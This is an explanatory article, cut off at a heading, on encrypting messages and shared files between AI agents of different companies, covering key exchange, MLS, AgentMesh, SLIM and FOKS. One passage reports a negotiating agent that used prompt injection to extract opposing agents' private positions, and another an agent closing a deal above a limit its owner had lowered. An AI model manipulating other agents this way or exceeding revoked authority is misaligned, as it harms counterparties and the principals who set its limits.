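# Encrypted federation of AI agents across organisations: what operators can and cannot see

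## Agents that work across organisations, and who holds the keys

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Most agents work inside a single company, where they write code, sort documents or answer customers' questions, but some now negotiate and trade with outsiders. Separately governed organisations form a federation when they connect their systems under shared rules or protocols, with no single owner. A federation's nodes are the servers that relay its messages or store its data, and the company that runs a node is often not one of the organisations using it.

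Encryption lets such a company carry messages and store files that it cannot read. Businesses want this because their agents handle prices, stock levels and plans that they would rather not leave in readable form on a stranger's server. But anyone monitoring the agents from the node, whether for fraud or malfunctions, cannot read the messages and files either.

### A purchase through someone else's server

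Suppose a pump manufacturer needs 10,000 steel housings. Its purchasing agent has a price ceiling of €45 apiece and the date the assembly line will run out of parts. The supplier's sales agent has a price floor and a record of the foundry's idle capacity. The agents exchange offers through a node run by a hosting company. The node also stores their shared order file, including quantities, prices, delivery dates and every later change. A server in the middle lets the agents exchange messages without being online at the same time, which is partly why *Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026), a proposal for messaging between organisations, uses servers.

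*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement agent much like this one. It draws on cost thresholds, inventory levels, supplier history and strategic priorities, and its owner decides in advance how far it may commit without human approval. A supplier who learned the €45 ceiling would have little reason to quote a lower price.

Some companies already use AI agents to negotiate, but negotiations with an agent on each side are mostly still to come. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, notes that Walmart's suppliers still negotiate through humans and treats negotiation between two agents as a near-term extension.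 The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reports production use of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in supply chains and finance, but the coordination it describes, across "tools, vendors, and environments", can all happen within one company. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few connect their agents to one another by design, even internally.

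### Who might see something

The manufacturer and the supplier are the principals. Each is also a deploying organisation, which means it runs an agent and is responsible for it. If a small supplier hires its sales agent from a broker, for example, the supplier is still the principal, but the broker is the deploying organisation. The broker probably also holds the keys, and the supplier depends on the broker for any record of what the agent did.

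The hosting company is the node operator. Each agent usually also relies on a model provider, the company whose language model does the planning. Unless the deploying organisation runs the model itself, its agent sends the provider the instructions and the negotiation so far, in readable form, whenever it needs a decision. Reid and colleagues count the provider and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, but for secrecy the provider is still a separate company with its own staff and logs.

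Under A2A, agents work together without exposing their reasoning, memory or tools to each other, a principle that *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes as opaque execution. The sales agent should therefore receive only what the purchasing agent chooses to send, but the purchasing agent can be tricked into sending more than it should. PYMNTS describes an MIT-led competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one of the high performers got opposing agents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the other agent will read). Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the opposing agent is the intended recipient.

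The last party is the outside auditor, who may be a regulator, an accountant or a court-appointed expert. The auditor starts with nothing and depends on what the other parties can hand over.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

Encryption uses a key, in effect a long random number, to turn readable plaintext into unreadable ciphertext. If both agents hold the same key, each can read what the other encrypts. Sharing that key secretly is difficult when the hosting company carries everything the agents exchange.

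Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. Each agent generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to anybody who asks. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the purchasing agent picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, while the sales agent picks *b* and sends *g^b*. The value *g* is public, but the arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *a* from *g^a*. The purchasing agent then computes *(g^b)^a* and the sales agent computes *(g^a)^b*. Both equal *g^(ab)*, from which they derive their shared key. The hosting company sees *g^a* and *g^b* but cannot compute *g^(ab)* from them.

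If the hosting company can pass off its own public keys as those of the two agents, it can run a separate exchange with each and read everything they send each other. To guard against this, *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) has an agent compare the key it fetches with the identity named in an invitation that came by another route. If the two do not match, the agent must break off the exchange. The document is an individual's draft specification that no standards body has endorsed.

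Once the agents share a key, they use authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag to each message. The sender computes the tag from the key and the ciphertext, and the recipient checks it. If anyone changes even a single bit on the way, the check fails and the recipient's software rejects the message. The tag shows the recipient that the message came from the other agent, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because both agents hold the same key and the manufacturer could have made up any message it claims to have received.

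A digital signature fills that gap. The sales agent uses its private key to compute a signature from the words "10,000 housings at €41". Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and only the holder of the private key could have made it, so the manufacturer can present it in court. Anyone who steals the private key can sign offers in the supplier's name.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two files with the same hash, so each company can keep the hash of the order file and check later that the file the node returns is the one they agreed on.

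### Why TLS leaves the order readable

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, encrypts a connection between two machines. Usually only the server proves its identity, and the caller relies on a credential such as a token, which a thief can copy and reuse. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents use mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity. This is an improvement, but in the example the machine at the other end belongs to the hosting company.

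Follow one offer through the node:

1. The purchasing agent opens a TLS connection to the node and sends the offer.
2. The node decrypts it, because the connection ends there.
3. The node's software reads the address and writes the offer to disk.
4. The node encrypts the offer again for a second TLS connection and sends it to the supplier's agent.

Between the second and fourth steps, the offer is in the node's memory as plaintext, and whoever controls the machine can copy it. Disk encryption doesn't protect the offer from the hosting company if the company holds the disk's key. According to Chapman, any gateway, broker or hosting provider that ends a TLS connection is in this position, as is the platform that operates either agent.

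Client-side encryption adds a layer inside the TLS connection. The purchasing agent encrypts the offer on its own machine with a key that the node never receives, so the node still has only ciphertext after removing the TLS layer. For messages, this is end-to-end encryption, which only the communicating parties can undo. The agents can also encrypt the order file before uploading it. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) studied agents on the Pilot Protocol, a network that already encrypts messages this way, so its relays cannot read them. Source, destination, packet size and timing stay visible. These are metadata, meaning facts about a message other than its content. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) finds that the newer end-to-end encrypted agent protocols also do not aim to hide who communicates with whom.

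| Party | What it can read with TLS alone | What it can read with client-side encryption added |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and supplier | Their own agent's records, the other side's messages, the order file | The same |
| Hosting company | Every message and the whole order file | Metadata and ciphertext |
| Model provider | Whatever its customer's agent sends to the model | The same |
| Other side's agent | The messages sent to it and the order file | The same |
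| Outside auditor | Whatever the two companies or the hosting company hand over | Whatever the two companies hand over; the hosting company has only metadata and ciphertext to give |

Only the rows for the hosting company and the auditor change. The auditor loses a source that had no stake in the deal and must instead ask the companies whose conduct may be in question.

### What a company gives up when its agents go outside

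How much that loss matters depends on what else binds the parties. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For instance, the manufacturer's purchasing agent might consult its stock-keeping agent. The manufacturer sets both agents' permissions, can log their activity and can stop them. It may still struggle to review so much activity or to reconstruct a decision that several agents shared, but no other organisation restricts its oversight.

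Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or take from a mediating party. The purchase of the housings belongs here if a standing contract covers it. The manufacturer cannot inspect how the supplier built or configured the sales agent, its own logs stop at the company boundary, and it cannot take back a commitment alone. Reid and colleagues illustrate this last limit with a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000, notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasted days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one company a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

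In open environments the agents meet with no shared framework. The manufacturer's agent might find an unknown foundry on the public internet and start bargaining. The company then also loses the common rules, the arbitrator and any assurance about who is on the other side, or whether it is an AI agent. A signature is also less useful here, because it proves control of a key but not which legal person holds it, and an agent that cheats can come back under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals.

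A company can change tier without noticing. If the manufacturer built its agent to negotiate with the supplier's human sales staff, and the supplier replaces them with an agent without telling the manufacturer, the manufacturer is now dealing with an agent it does not govern.

Encryption causes the most difficulty in the federated tier. Some of the safeguards that Reid and colleagues assign to the shared framework, such as enforcing a common message format or confining agents to monitored channels, are easiest to run on a node that can read the traffic. If the node holds only ciphertext, the two companies must run the checks on their own systems or agree to report to someone who will.

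### Reading, tampering and finding out

People who ask whether such an arrangement is secure often treat three questions as one: who can read the data, who can change or withhold it, and who can find out afterwards what happened. The answers can differ within a single system.

Client-side encryption settles much of the first question, because the hosting company can't read the messages and only the parties who can decrypt them can. Chapman proposes that each message carry a signed statement of the purpose for which the recipient may use it, but concedes that a recipient who has the plaintext can ignore the statement.

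On the second, authenticated encryption exposes any change to a message, and a company that kept the hash of the order file can detect a changed copy. Neither measure guarantees delivery. The hosting company can still delay the supplier's best offer until the manufacturer has bought elsewhere, or delete the order file, without reading either. Chapman writes that the encryption "protects content, not availability". If the agents sign their messages but do not encrypt them, the hosting company can read every offer but cannot forge one.

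Investigating what happened afterwards requires records that someone can read and trust. A signed offer remains good evidence after the conversation has ended, whatever the hosting company's logs contain. For a whole chain of events, Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation sign the log of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system link the logs. They note that signing a log entry commits the company to its accuracy but does not prove that the action took place. If both companies want to keep the deal hidden, they can also decline to produce the logs or the keys.

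Proposals for these federations differ mainly in what they prioritise. Some would prevent operators from reading content, so that a curious or hacked hosting company has none to reveal. Others would keep agents visible to outside overseers, on the ground that some harms can be seen only by watching several companies' agents at once. A compromise is to let the deploying organisations, which hold the keys, decrypt and audit the records that the node cannot read. The remaining approach is to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep a running program's memory unreadable even to the machine's owner.

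## The case for relays that cannot read agents' messages

If a hosting company can read the pump manufacturer's offers, a hacker who breaks into its node can read them too, an employee can copy them, and a court can order the company to produce them. The operator of Moltbook, for instance, left private messages between agents exposed to outsiders. If the agents encrypt their messages end to end, the hosting company can expose only ciphertext, and neither the manufacturer nor the supplier has to judge how careful its staff are.

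The argument gets stronger as more companies handle each message. Chapman sees agents moving from work inside one organisation to dealings between two businesses, or between a citizen and a public body. He considers TLS insufficient whenever the two sides are independent and the content is confidential. Most of the messaging software that companies already run offers little more than TLS. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) compares five established options, including Kafka and MQTT, with a newer one called SLIM. Only SLIM had built-in end-to-end encryption. The Cisco engineers who made the comparison also wrote SLIM's specification.

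### A credit score passed along a chain of agents

A relay may itself be an agent. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a loan applicant's credit score. Its request goes through three other agents before it reaches the one with access to the score, and the answer comes back the same way. All three intermediaries can read the score unless it is encrypted so that only the requesting agent can decrypt it.

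A secret is less safe with an agent than on a plain server, because the agent's language model may repeat what it has read. Karthikeyan and colleagues at J.P. Morgan argue that this can happen without an attacker, because models make random mistakes. They cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 leaked private data in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, but their objection doesn't depend on the exact rate, because they hold that a bank or hospital cannot accept any rate above zero. They also argue that a filter built on another language model will sometimes fail.

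AgentCrypt encrypts data in ordinary software outside the model. It uses identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text, such as "Aaron's manager", can serve as a public key. A central key authority gives the matching private key to whoever qualifies. Someone labels every cell of a database with an access policy in advance, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it under that policy before the agent receives it. Suppose a personnel agent requests Aron's salary for his manager, Alice, but the agent confuses Aron with Aaron. The assistant agent then fetches Aaron's salary, and Alice receives a ciphertext that she cannot decrypt because she is not Aaron's manager.

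Calculations are harder to protect, because the agent has to work on the data. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, but the answer tells her something about Charlie's pay. By default, AgentCrypt encrypts each result so that only someone entitled to every input can open it, which means Alice can't read the answer.

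The researchers tested this on 914 scenarios generated with GPT-4o and checked by hand. The agents completed the task correctly in about 84% of the scenarios, and no private data leaked in any of them. In 36 scenarios where data went to the wrong agent in a four-hop chain, the agents were correct only about 48% of the time. In 12 scenarios modelled on real data thefts, they were never correct, but again no data leaked.

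The perfect privacy score mostly follows from the design, since an agent that has only ciphertext can't disclose the plaintext by sending it to the wrong place. The benchmark is more informative about how often the work itself goes wrong. It also assumes the labels are correct. The system stops with an error when a label is missing, but a wrong label causes it to encrypt the data for the wrong people.

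Identity-based encryption is also a problem for companies that don't trust each other, because whoever runs the key authority can use its master key to derive everyone's private key and read everything. The messaging protocols below avoid this by having each agent generate its own keys.

### Starting a conversation with an agent that is offline

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (2026) is a draft specification for encrypted messages between two agents. It follows the Signal protocol, which the Signal app and WhatsApp use for human conversations.

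In a basic Diffie–Hellman exchange each side waits for the other's public value, which is awkward if the supplier's agent is offline. AgentMesh agents instead leave public values, called pre-keys, with a registry in advance. The sales agent publishes three kinds of key:

- a long-lived identity key, *g^b*;
- a signed pre-key, *g^s*, which it should replace every seven days and which carries its signature;
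- a stock of at least ten one-time pre-keys, each of which, *g^o*, serves for a single conversation.

The purchasing agent has its own identity key, *g^a*. To open a conversation, it fetches the sales agent's keys from the registry, checks the signature on *g^s*, and picks a new secret number *e* for this conversation alone. It then computes four Diffie–Hellman values.

| Value | Purchasing agent computes | Sales agent computes | What it contributes |
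|---|---|---|---|
| *g^(as)* | *(g^s)^a* | *(g^a)^s* | Ties the conversation to the purchasing agent's identity |
| *g^(eb)* | *(g^b)^e* | *(g^e)^b* | Ties it to the sales agent's identity |
| *g^(es)* | *(g^s)^e* | *(g^e)^s* | Adds a secret that the identity keys alone cannot reproduce |
| *g^(eo)* | *(g^o)^e* | *(g^e)^o* | Adds a secret that both sides use only once |

The agent joins the four values and runs them through a function based on SHA-256, which outputs a 32-byte shared secret. Its first message includes *g^a*, *g^e* and the number of the one-time key it used. When the sales agent comes back online, it computes the same four values using its own private numbers, derives the same secret and deletes *o*. The relay may have seen every public value, but it cannot compute any of the four values used to derive the secret.

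If the registry has run out of one-time keys, the agents use only the first three values. This is slightly weaker because someone who recorded the opening messages and later stole both *b* and *s* could compute all three values and read those messages. If the agents had used the fourth value, the thief would also need *o*, which no longer exists.

### A new key for every message

If the agents used one secret for the whole negotiation, a single theft would expose every offer. They use it instead to start a chain of keys. From the current chain key *c*, each agent computes two values with HMAC, a hash function that takes a key as well as an input:

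message key = HMAC(*c*, 1)

next chain key = HMAC(*c*, 2)

The sender encrypts one message with the message key, deletes that key and moves on to the next chain key. Nobody can feasibly run HMAC backwards, so someone who steals the current chain key cannot recover earlier message keys. This property is called forward secrecy.

The thief could still compute every later key in the chain. To prevent that, each message also carries a Diffie–Hellman public value, and the agents generate new values as they reply to each other. When an agent receives a new value, it mixes the resulting secret into its keys and starts a new chain. Once the agents have exchanged new values, a thief who copied the earlier keys but has lost access to the machine can't compute the new ones. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security. It depends on replies, so if the purchasing agent sends 20 messages in a row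 without an answer, all 20 keys come from the same chain.

Forward secrecy also has practical limits. Messages can arrive out of order, so the recipient stores the keys for up to 100 skipped messages until those messages arrive. An agent usually keeps a readable record of the negotiation because its language model needs the earlier offers to plan the next one, and a thief who finds that record can read it without any keys.

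### The relay's inbox

If the sales agent is offline, the relay puts the encrypted message in an inbox and delivers it when the agent reconnects. Once the agent acknowledges the message, the relay deletes its copy. By default, the relay keeps undelivered messages for 72 hours. An offer sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday therefore expires at 5 p.m. on Monday, and a supplier whose agent is down over a long weekend never gets it.

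The limit also restricts what a court could obtain from an honest relay to a few days of undelivered ciphertext and whatever the relay recorded about senders, recipients and times. A dishonest relay can keep copies indefinitely.

Under the specification, the relay can read the request one agent sends another before they exchange keys, although Microsoft describes the relay as seeing only ciphertext. This signed request, called a "knock", can be accepted or refused by the recipient's policy software. The agents have no shared key at this point, and the message format provides for a signature but no encryption. Microsoft's sample knock mentions a refund to a customer and gives its number. A purchasing agent that knocked with "10,000 steel housings, delivery by March" would reveal its planned order to the company hosting the relay before the encrypted conversation began.

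### Fifty agents in one conversation

AgentMesh covers only pairs of agents. A large order might involve 50 agents, belonging to several foundries, carriers, insurers and customs brokers. If every pair needs its own session, the order requires 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 sessions, and an agent has to encrypt a message 49 times to send it to all the others.

As a shortcut, each agent can give the other 49 a single key for all its messages. But according to Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, an attacker who learns such a key can often keep reading that agent's messages indefinitely, and renewing everyone's keys takes a number of messages that grows with the square of the group's size.

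Their protocol, MLS, has been an internet standard since 2023. It places the group's members at the ends of a tree's branches and gives each branching point a key pair. A member may know a branching point's private key only if the member sits below it. All members sit below the root, so they can all derive the group's shared secret from it.

Take four agents, A, B, C and D, with one branching point above A and B, another above C and D, and the root on top. Agent A suspects that someone has stolen its keys and wants to replace them:

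1. A makes a new key pair for itself and a new secret for the point above A and B.
2. From that secret it derives a new one for the root.
3. It encrypts the lower secret for B, which can then derive the root secret too.
4. It encrypts the root secret once, with the key that C and D share.

Agent A has encrypted twice instead of three times, which is a small saving, but with 50 agents the saving is large. The number of places in the tree must be a power of two, so it has 64 places, 14 of them empty, and is six levels deep. An agent that replaces its keys needs about six encryptions instead of 49. If all 50 agents replace their keys once, the total is about 300 encryptions instead of 2,450. For ordinary messages, the sender encrypts once with a key that the whole group can derive, and the relay distributes the copies.

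A key change takes six encryptions only if the tree has all its keys, and a new group's tree does not. If one agent has just added the other 49, most branching points are blank because the members below them have not yet supplied keys. The founder's next key change then takes 49 encryptions. That number falls as other members replace their own keys and fill in the blanks.

Each change of keys or membership starts a new period, called an epoch, with a new group secret. A foundry that joins for the second round of bidding can't decrypt messages from the first, and if the group removes a losing foundry, it can't decrypt later messages. However, forward secrecy in a group depends on every member deleting its old keys. All the members can derive the same message keys, so an agent that has been offline for a month may still have keys that the others deleted long ago. Barnes and colleagues recommend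 removing such members.

### Signed offers with a purpose and an expiry date

MLS lets each application decide how members prove who they are. In the simplest arrangement, a member states a name, and an attacker could state someone else's. Chapman prevents this by making an agent's name an encoding of its public signature key and requiring the agent to use the same key as its MLS signature key. Before admitting a member, the software extracts the key from the name and rejects the newcomer unless the two keys are identical. The drawback is that anyone who steals the matching private key can both join groups as the agent and sign offers in its name.

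Inside the encrypted session, agents send what Chapman calls Governed Objects. For a price offer, the object would contain an identifier, the sales agent's name, the time, the type of data, the offer itself, a purpose such as "coordination:proposal", an optional expiry time and a signature over all of these. AgentMesh signs the opening knock but not the messages that follow, so the manufacturer could not use an AgentMesh message to prove to a court what the supplier offered unless the agents added their own signatures.

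A signature is also useful when an offer passes through other agents. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* points out that mutual TLS protects each hop but doesn't stop an intermediary agent from altering the content. A signature exposes the alteration, but it can also fail when the data is the same, because software can write the fields in a different order, which changes the bytes. Chapman therefore prescribes a fixed order with no optional spaces, and he advises against decimal fractions because programming languages write them differently. An agent would give a price of €41 as 4,100 cents.

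The receiving agent must make six checks, in this order, before it acts on an object:

1. The object has all the required fields.
2. The signature matches the key in the issuer's name.
3. The issuer is the same agent as the MLS member that sent the message.
4. The object has not expired.
5. The receiver has not already accepted an object with this identifier from this issuer.
6. The receiver's own settings allow the stated purpose in this context.

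The third check catches reposted offers that the second lets through. Suppose the foundry gives a broker a signed offer of €41, valid for a month, in a private conversation. A week later the broker is in a group with the foundry and the manufacturer. The foundry's costs have gone up, and it hasn't quoted the manufacturer any price. The broker posts the old offer to the group. The signature is genuine, the offer has not expired, the manufacturer has never seen its identifier, and the purpose is an ordinary one, so all the other checks pass. Without the third check, the purchasing agent would conclude that the foundry had just offered it €41. With it, the agent rejects the offer because the object names the foundry and the MLS message names the broker. An honest broker that wants to pass on a foundry's price would have to put it in an object it signs itself.

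Chapman's own software initially checked expiry incorrectly. A sender can give an object's lifetime in seconds, a fixed end date, or both. The software let the date override the lifetime, so a sender could keep a short-lived object valid by adding a date far in the future. Tests written from the specification revealed the mistake, and the software now uses whichever expiry time is earlier.

### SLIM and the setting that matters

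SLIM comes from AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents. AGNTCY (2026) presents it as the layer beneath A2A. A2A defines the format of the agents' messages, and SLIM delivers them. SLIM's routing nodes forward messages using names made up of an organisation, a namespace, a service and an individual agent. A moderator adds and removes the members of a group.

Muscariello and colleagues' July 2026 comparison says that a routing node sees only the channel's name and encrypted content, even when the TLS connection ends at that node. This is true only if the agents use MLS. The November version of the specification, *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), makes MLS optional. Without it, the nodes can read whatever TLS delivers to them. The check that ties an agent's name to a verified identity is also optional. A manufacturer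 whose supplier proposes to "use SLIM" still has to ask whether the supplier has enabled both.

The July comparison also lists as an advantage that operators can eject a compromised agent immediately by cancelling its access token, without changing the key tree. Cancelling the token stops the agent from connecting. But until the group starts a new epoch without it, the agent still has the current keys and could decrypt any messages that reached it by another route.

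| | AgentMesh | Chapman | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Pairs | Pairs and groups | Pairs and groups |
| End-to-end encryption | Always, after the opening knock | Default, and mandatory for confidential content where an MLS session is possible | Optional |
| Agent's name | Contains a hash of its public key | Contains the public key | A routing name, with an optional identity check |
| Messages for offline agents | Relay stores them for 72 hours by default | Separate rules, outside the draft | Nodes do not store them |

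### What a registry, relay or recipient can still do

Encryption protects the manufacturer only if its agent encrypts to the right key. In AgentMesh the agent gets that key from the registry, and Microsoft acknowledges that a compromised registry can substitute its own keys. The registry's operator could then read every offer if it also intercepted the messages. This attack is easiest when the same company runs the registry and the relay, so having unrelated companies run them is a simple precaution.

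The names in AgentMesh allow a better check. Each contains the first 20 bytes of a SHA-256 hash of the agent's public key. If the manufacturer has the sales agent's name from a signed contract, its own agent can hash the key that the registry supplies and compare the result with the name. Microsoft's steps for starting a session do not include this comparison, so a developer who follows them exactly may leave it out. The comparison is also useless if the manufacturer's agent found the name through the registry's search. Chapman's check of an invitation that arrives by another route similarly depends on the manufacturer having reason to trust that route.

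MLS has a similar dependency. Barnes and colleagues assume a trusted authentication service, which vouches for members' keys, and a largely untrusted delivery service, which carries the messages. They regard a compromised authentication service as a much more serious problem than a compromised delivery service, because it can join new groups in somebody else's name. A possible remedy is key transparency, in which the authentication service publishes a log of the keys it vouches for. A supplier can spot a key it never created only if it watches the log, and the impostor may have read some messages before the supplier notices.

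A relay that cannot read or forge messages can still drop or delay them. In MLS each sender numbers its messages, so the recipient can notice a gap, although it can't always tell an attack from an ordinary network fault. Barnes and colleagues describe how a relay could also help an attacker read messages. Suppose an attacker has copied a foundry's keys, and the foundry sends the group a key change that would lock the attacker out. If the relay discards that message, the old keys stay in use and the attacker can keep reading. The agents can defend themselves by demanding encrypted acknowledgements and switching to another relay when none arrive, but they need another relay available.

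The relay's operator can also store ciphertext and decrypt it later if a quantum computer becomes able to break the key exchange. Microsoft lists this as a known limitation of AgentMesh and plans to add a quantum-resistant method in a later version. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* recommends combining a conventional method with a quantum-resistant one in the meantime, so that an attacker has to break both.

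The recipient can still ignore the stated purpose. Chapman claims too much in replying that the signed purpose "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one". If the manufacturer shares its sales forecast for planning deliveries and the supplier uses it to set prices, nothing in the protocol reveals the misuse. Even if the manufacturer finds out some other way, its own signature on the forecast proves what it wrote, but not that the supplier received it. To prove that, the manufacturer would need a receipt signed by the supplier's agent.

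### How much of this is in use

The underlying cryptography is well established for messaging between people, but its use between agents is much newer. Microsoft lists WhatsApp, Signal and Google Messages as users of the Signal protocol, and Cisco Webex and Wire as early users of MLS.

AgentMesh had a working Python implementation of its encryption when Microsoft published the draft in April 2026, but the specification still had placeholders instead of the values needed to test other implementations. Chapman's protocol runs in one open-source program, Atom, on what he describes as a "small public network", and his test of recovery after a restart used three agents. Karthikeyan and colleagues ran AgentCrypt with Google's agent toolkit and A2A, on synthetic databases. SLIM has gone furthest, and Muscariello and colleagues call it a new entrant with early production deployments, but they don't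 say who runs them. None of the three messaging specifications names two independent companies whose agents do business through it.

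## The case for storage nodes that cannot read shared state

A relay can delete a message as soon as the recipient has it, but the hosting company has to keep the order file for the steel housings from the first quote to the final delivery. If the company can read the file, a hacker who breaks in once gets a year of prices, quantities and production dates. In *FOKS*, a lecture at MIT, Krohn (2026) points out that most cloud services store data in plaintext or keep the key practically beside the encrypted copy, and that customers can never be sure their data has been deleted. Encrypted Spaces, a research project, adds that data shared with a small group can end up being used to train somebody's AI model.

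Many people already store their work on servers that can't read it. CryptPad, an encrypted office suite, has hundreds of thousands of users a month. Police once seized a CryptPad server that Germany's Pirate Party ran for the public, and the server had no keys to the documents on it.

### Why a file is harder to protect than a message

The messaging protocols delete each key after use, but a shared file can't work that way. If the supplier adds a scheduling agent in May, that agent needs the quantities agreed in March, so somebody has to keep the March keys. When an agent leaves, the others must change the keys without losing access to the older data. Several agents may also edit the file at the same time, and the node can't resolve the conflict because it can't read the edits.

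Encryption alone doesn't stop the hosting company from returning an old copy. Suppose the companies raise the quantity from 8,000 to 10,000 and the node then sends out last week's file. The authentication tag is still valid because the file was genuine last week. A company that made the latest edit can compare hashes, but one that is waiting for the other side's edit doesn't know which hash to expect. The hosting company can also leave out an edit, or create a fork by showing each company a different history.

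Tampering with stored data can be as damaging as reading it. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, a 2004 paper by Li, Krohn and colleagues on a file system for untrusted servers, describes how in 2003 an attacker took over the main source code server of Debian, a free operating system. Nothing on that server was secret, but the administrators had to freeze development for several days while they checked for damage.

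### Keys for machines, agents and teams

The Federated Open Key Service (FOKS) is open-source software for sharing encrypted files. Anyone can run a server, and people with accounts on different servers can work together, much as with email. Krohn designed it as a successor to Keybase, an earlier encrypted service that depended on a single company's servers.

Krohn (2025), in *The Federated Open Key Service (FOKS)*, describes three layers of keys:

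- Each device generates its own key pair, and the private key never leaves it.
- Each user has a per-user key, which starts as a random 32-byte seed. The user's software encrypts the seed separately for each of the user's devices.
- Each team has a per-team key, whose seed a team administrator's software encrypts for each member's per-user key.

In the example, each agent would have a user account, and the machines it runs on would be its devices. If the sales agent moves to a second machine, its software encrypts one seed for the new machine. The new machine can then open everything the agent could open before, and no files need to be re-encrypted.

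A team can also join another team. Say the supplier has a foundry team made up of its sales agent, its scheduling agent and a human sales manager. The manufacturer creates an order team, which holds the order file, and adds the foundry team as a member. To open the file, the sales agent uses its device key to decrypt its user key, its user key to decrypt the foundry team's key, and that key to decrypt the order team's key. The manufacturer doesn't need to know how many agents the supplier has.

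The hosting company stores the encrypted seeds but can't open them. It might instead try to add a member of its own, so that the other members' software encrypts the next key for an impostor. FOKS prevents this with a signed membership chain for every team. Each link in the chain has a number, the hash of the previous link, the change in membership, any new public keys and a signature. The order team's chain might begin like this:

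1. The manufacturer's procurement manager creates the team, with herself and the purchasing agent as members.
2. She adds the foundry team.
3. She adds a carrier's team.

An agent's software replays the chain from the start and checks that each new link carries the signature of someone the earlier links authorised. The hosting company can't add a link because it has no authorised key. It also can't remove the second link, because the third contains the second's hash.

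Only people and teams with accounts on the order team's server can own or administer the team. If the supplier uses a different server, the manufacturer alone decides who belongs to the order team. The supplier still decides who belongs to the foundry team, so it can give a new agent access to the order without asking the manufacturer.

### When the supplier retires an agent

The supplier now replaces its sales agent with one from another vendor. The foundry team's key changes first, and the order team's key changes after it:

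1. The supplier's sales manager signs a link that removes the old agent from the foundry team.
2. Her software generates a new foundry key and encrypts it for the remaining members. It also encrypts the old foundry key with the new one, so that they can still open older files.
3. The retired agent still has the old foundry key, which opens the order team's current key. The procurement manager's software, which checks all her teams in the background, notices that the foundry's key has changed.
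4. Her software generates a new order key, encrypts it for the manufacturer's members, the carrier and the new foundry key, and adds a signed link to the order team's chain.
5. From then on, the agents encrypt new entries in the order file with the new order key.

There can be a delay between the two key changes. Krohn notes that all the administrators may be offline or one of the servers may be down for maintenance. If the supplier removes the agent on Friday evening and the procurement manager's computer is off until Monday, the retired agent's keys can still decrypt whatever the others write over the weekend. The manufacturer can shorten the delay by giving administrator rights to a machine that is always on.

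| Contents of the order file | Can the retired agent read them? |
|---|---|
| Anything it copied in readable form before its removal | Yes, permanently |
| Older entries that exist only as ciphertext on the node | Yes, if it can get the ciphertext |
| Entries written after its removal but before the order key changed | Yes, if it can get the ciphertext |
| Entries encrypted with the new order key | No |

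An honest node would refuse to send the retired agent any ciphertext. But if the broker that ran the agent kept its keys, and an employee of the hosting company leaked the old ciphertext, the broker could read it. FOKS's documentation calls this an inherent limitation of storing data on a server and assumes that the server deletes old ciphertext when the keys change. For large files, this takes an extra step. FOKS encrypts each one with a key made from the file's own random seed and encrypts the seed with the team key. After a removal, FOKS has to re-encrypt only the seed, which is quick, but an agent that kept the seed could still decrypt the file until someone re-encrypted the contents as well.

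The same process works when an agent loses a machine but stays on the team. The agent revokes the lost device and gets a new user key, and the foundry and order teams then change their keys in turn.

Removal can fail completely if teams join each other in a loop. Suppose the foundry team belongs to the order team, the order team belongs to the carrier's team, and the carrier's team belongs to the foundry team. The retired agent's old foundry key opens the order key, which opens the carrier's key. When the supplier creates a new foundry key, it has to encrypt it for the carrier's team, which is a member. The retired agent can therefore use the carrier's key to open the new foundry key. Krohn finds that no sequence of separate key changes locks the agent out.

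FOKS avoids loops by giving each team a range of numbers. A team can join another only if its whole range lies below the other's. With a range of 1 to 128, the foundry team can join an order team whose range starts at 128, but the order team can then never join the foundry team, because ranges can shrink but not grow. This is cruder than searching for loops, but a search could miss one if two servers each approved a new member at the same moment.

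### One hash for the whole server

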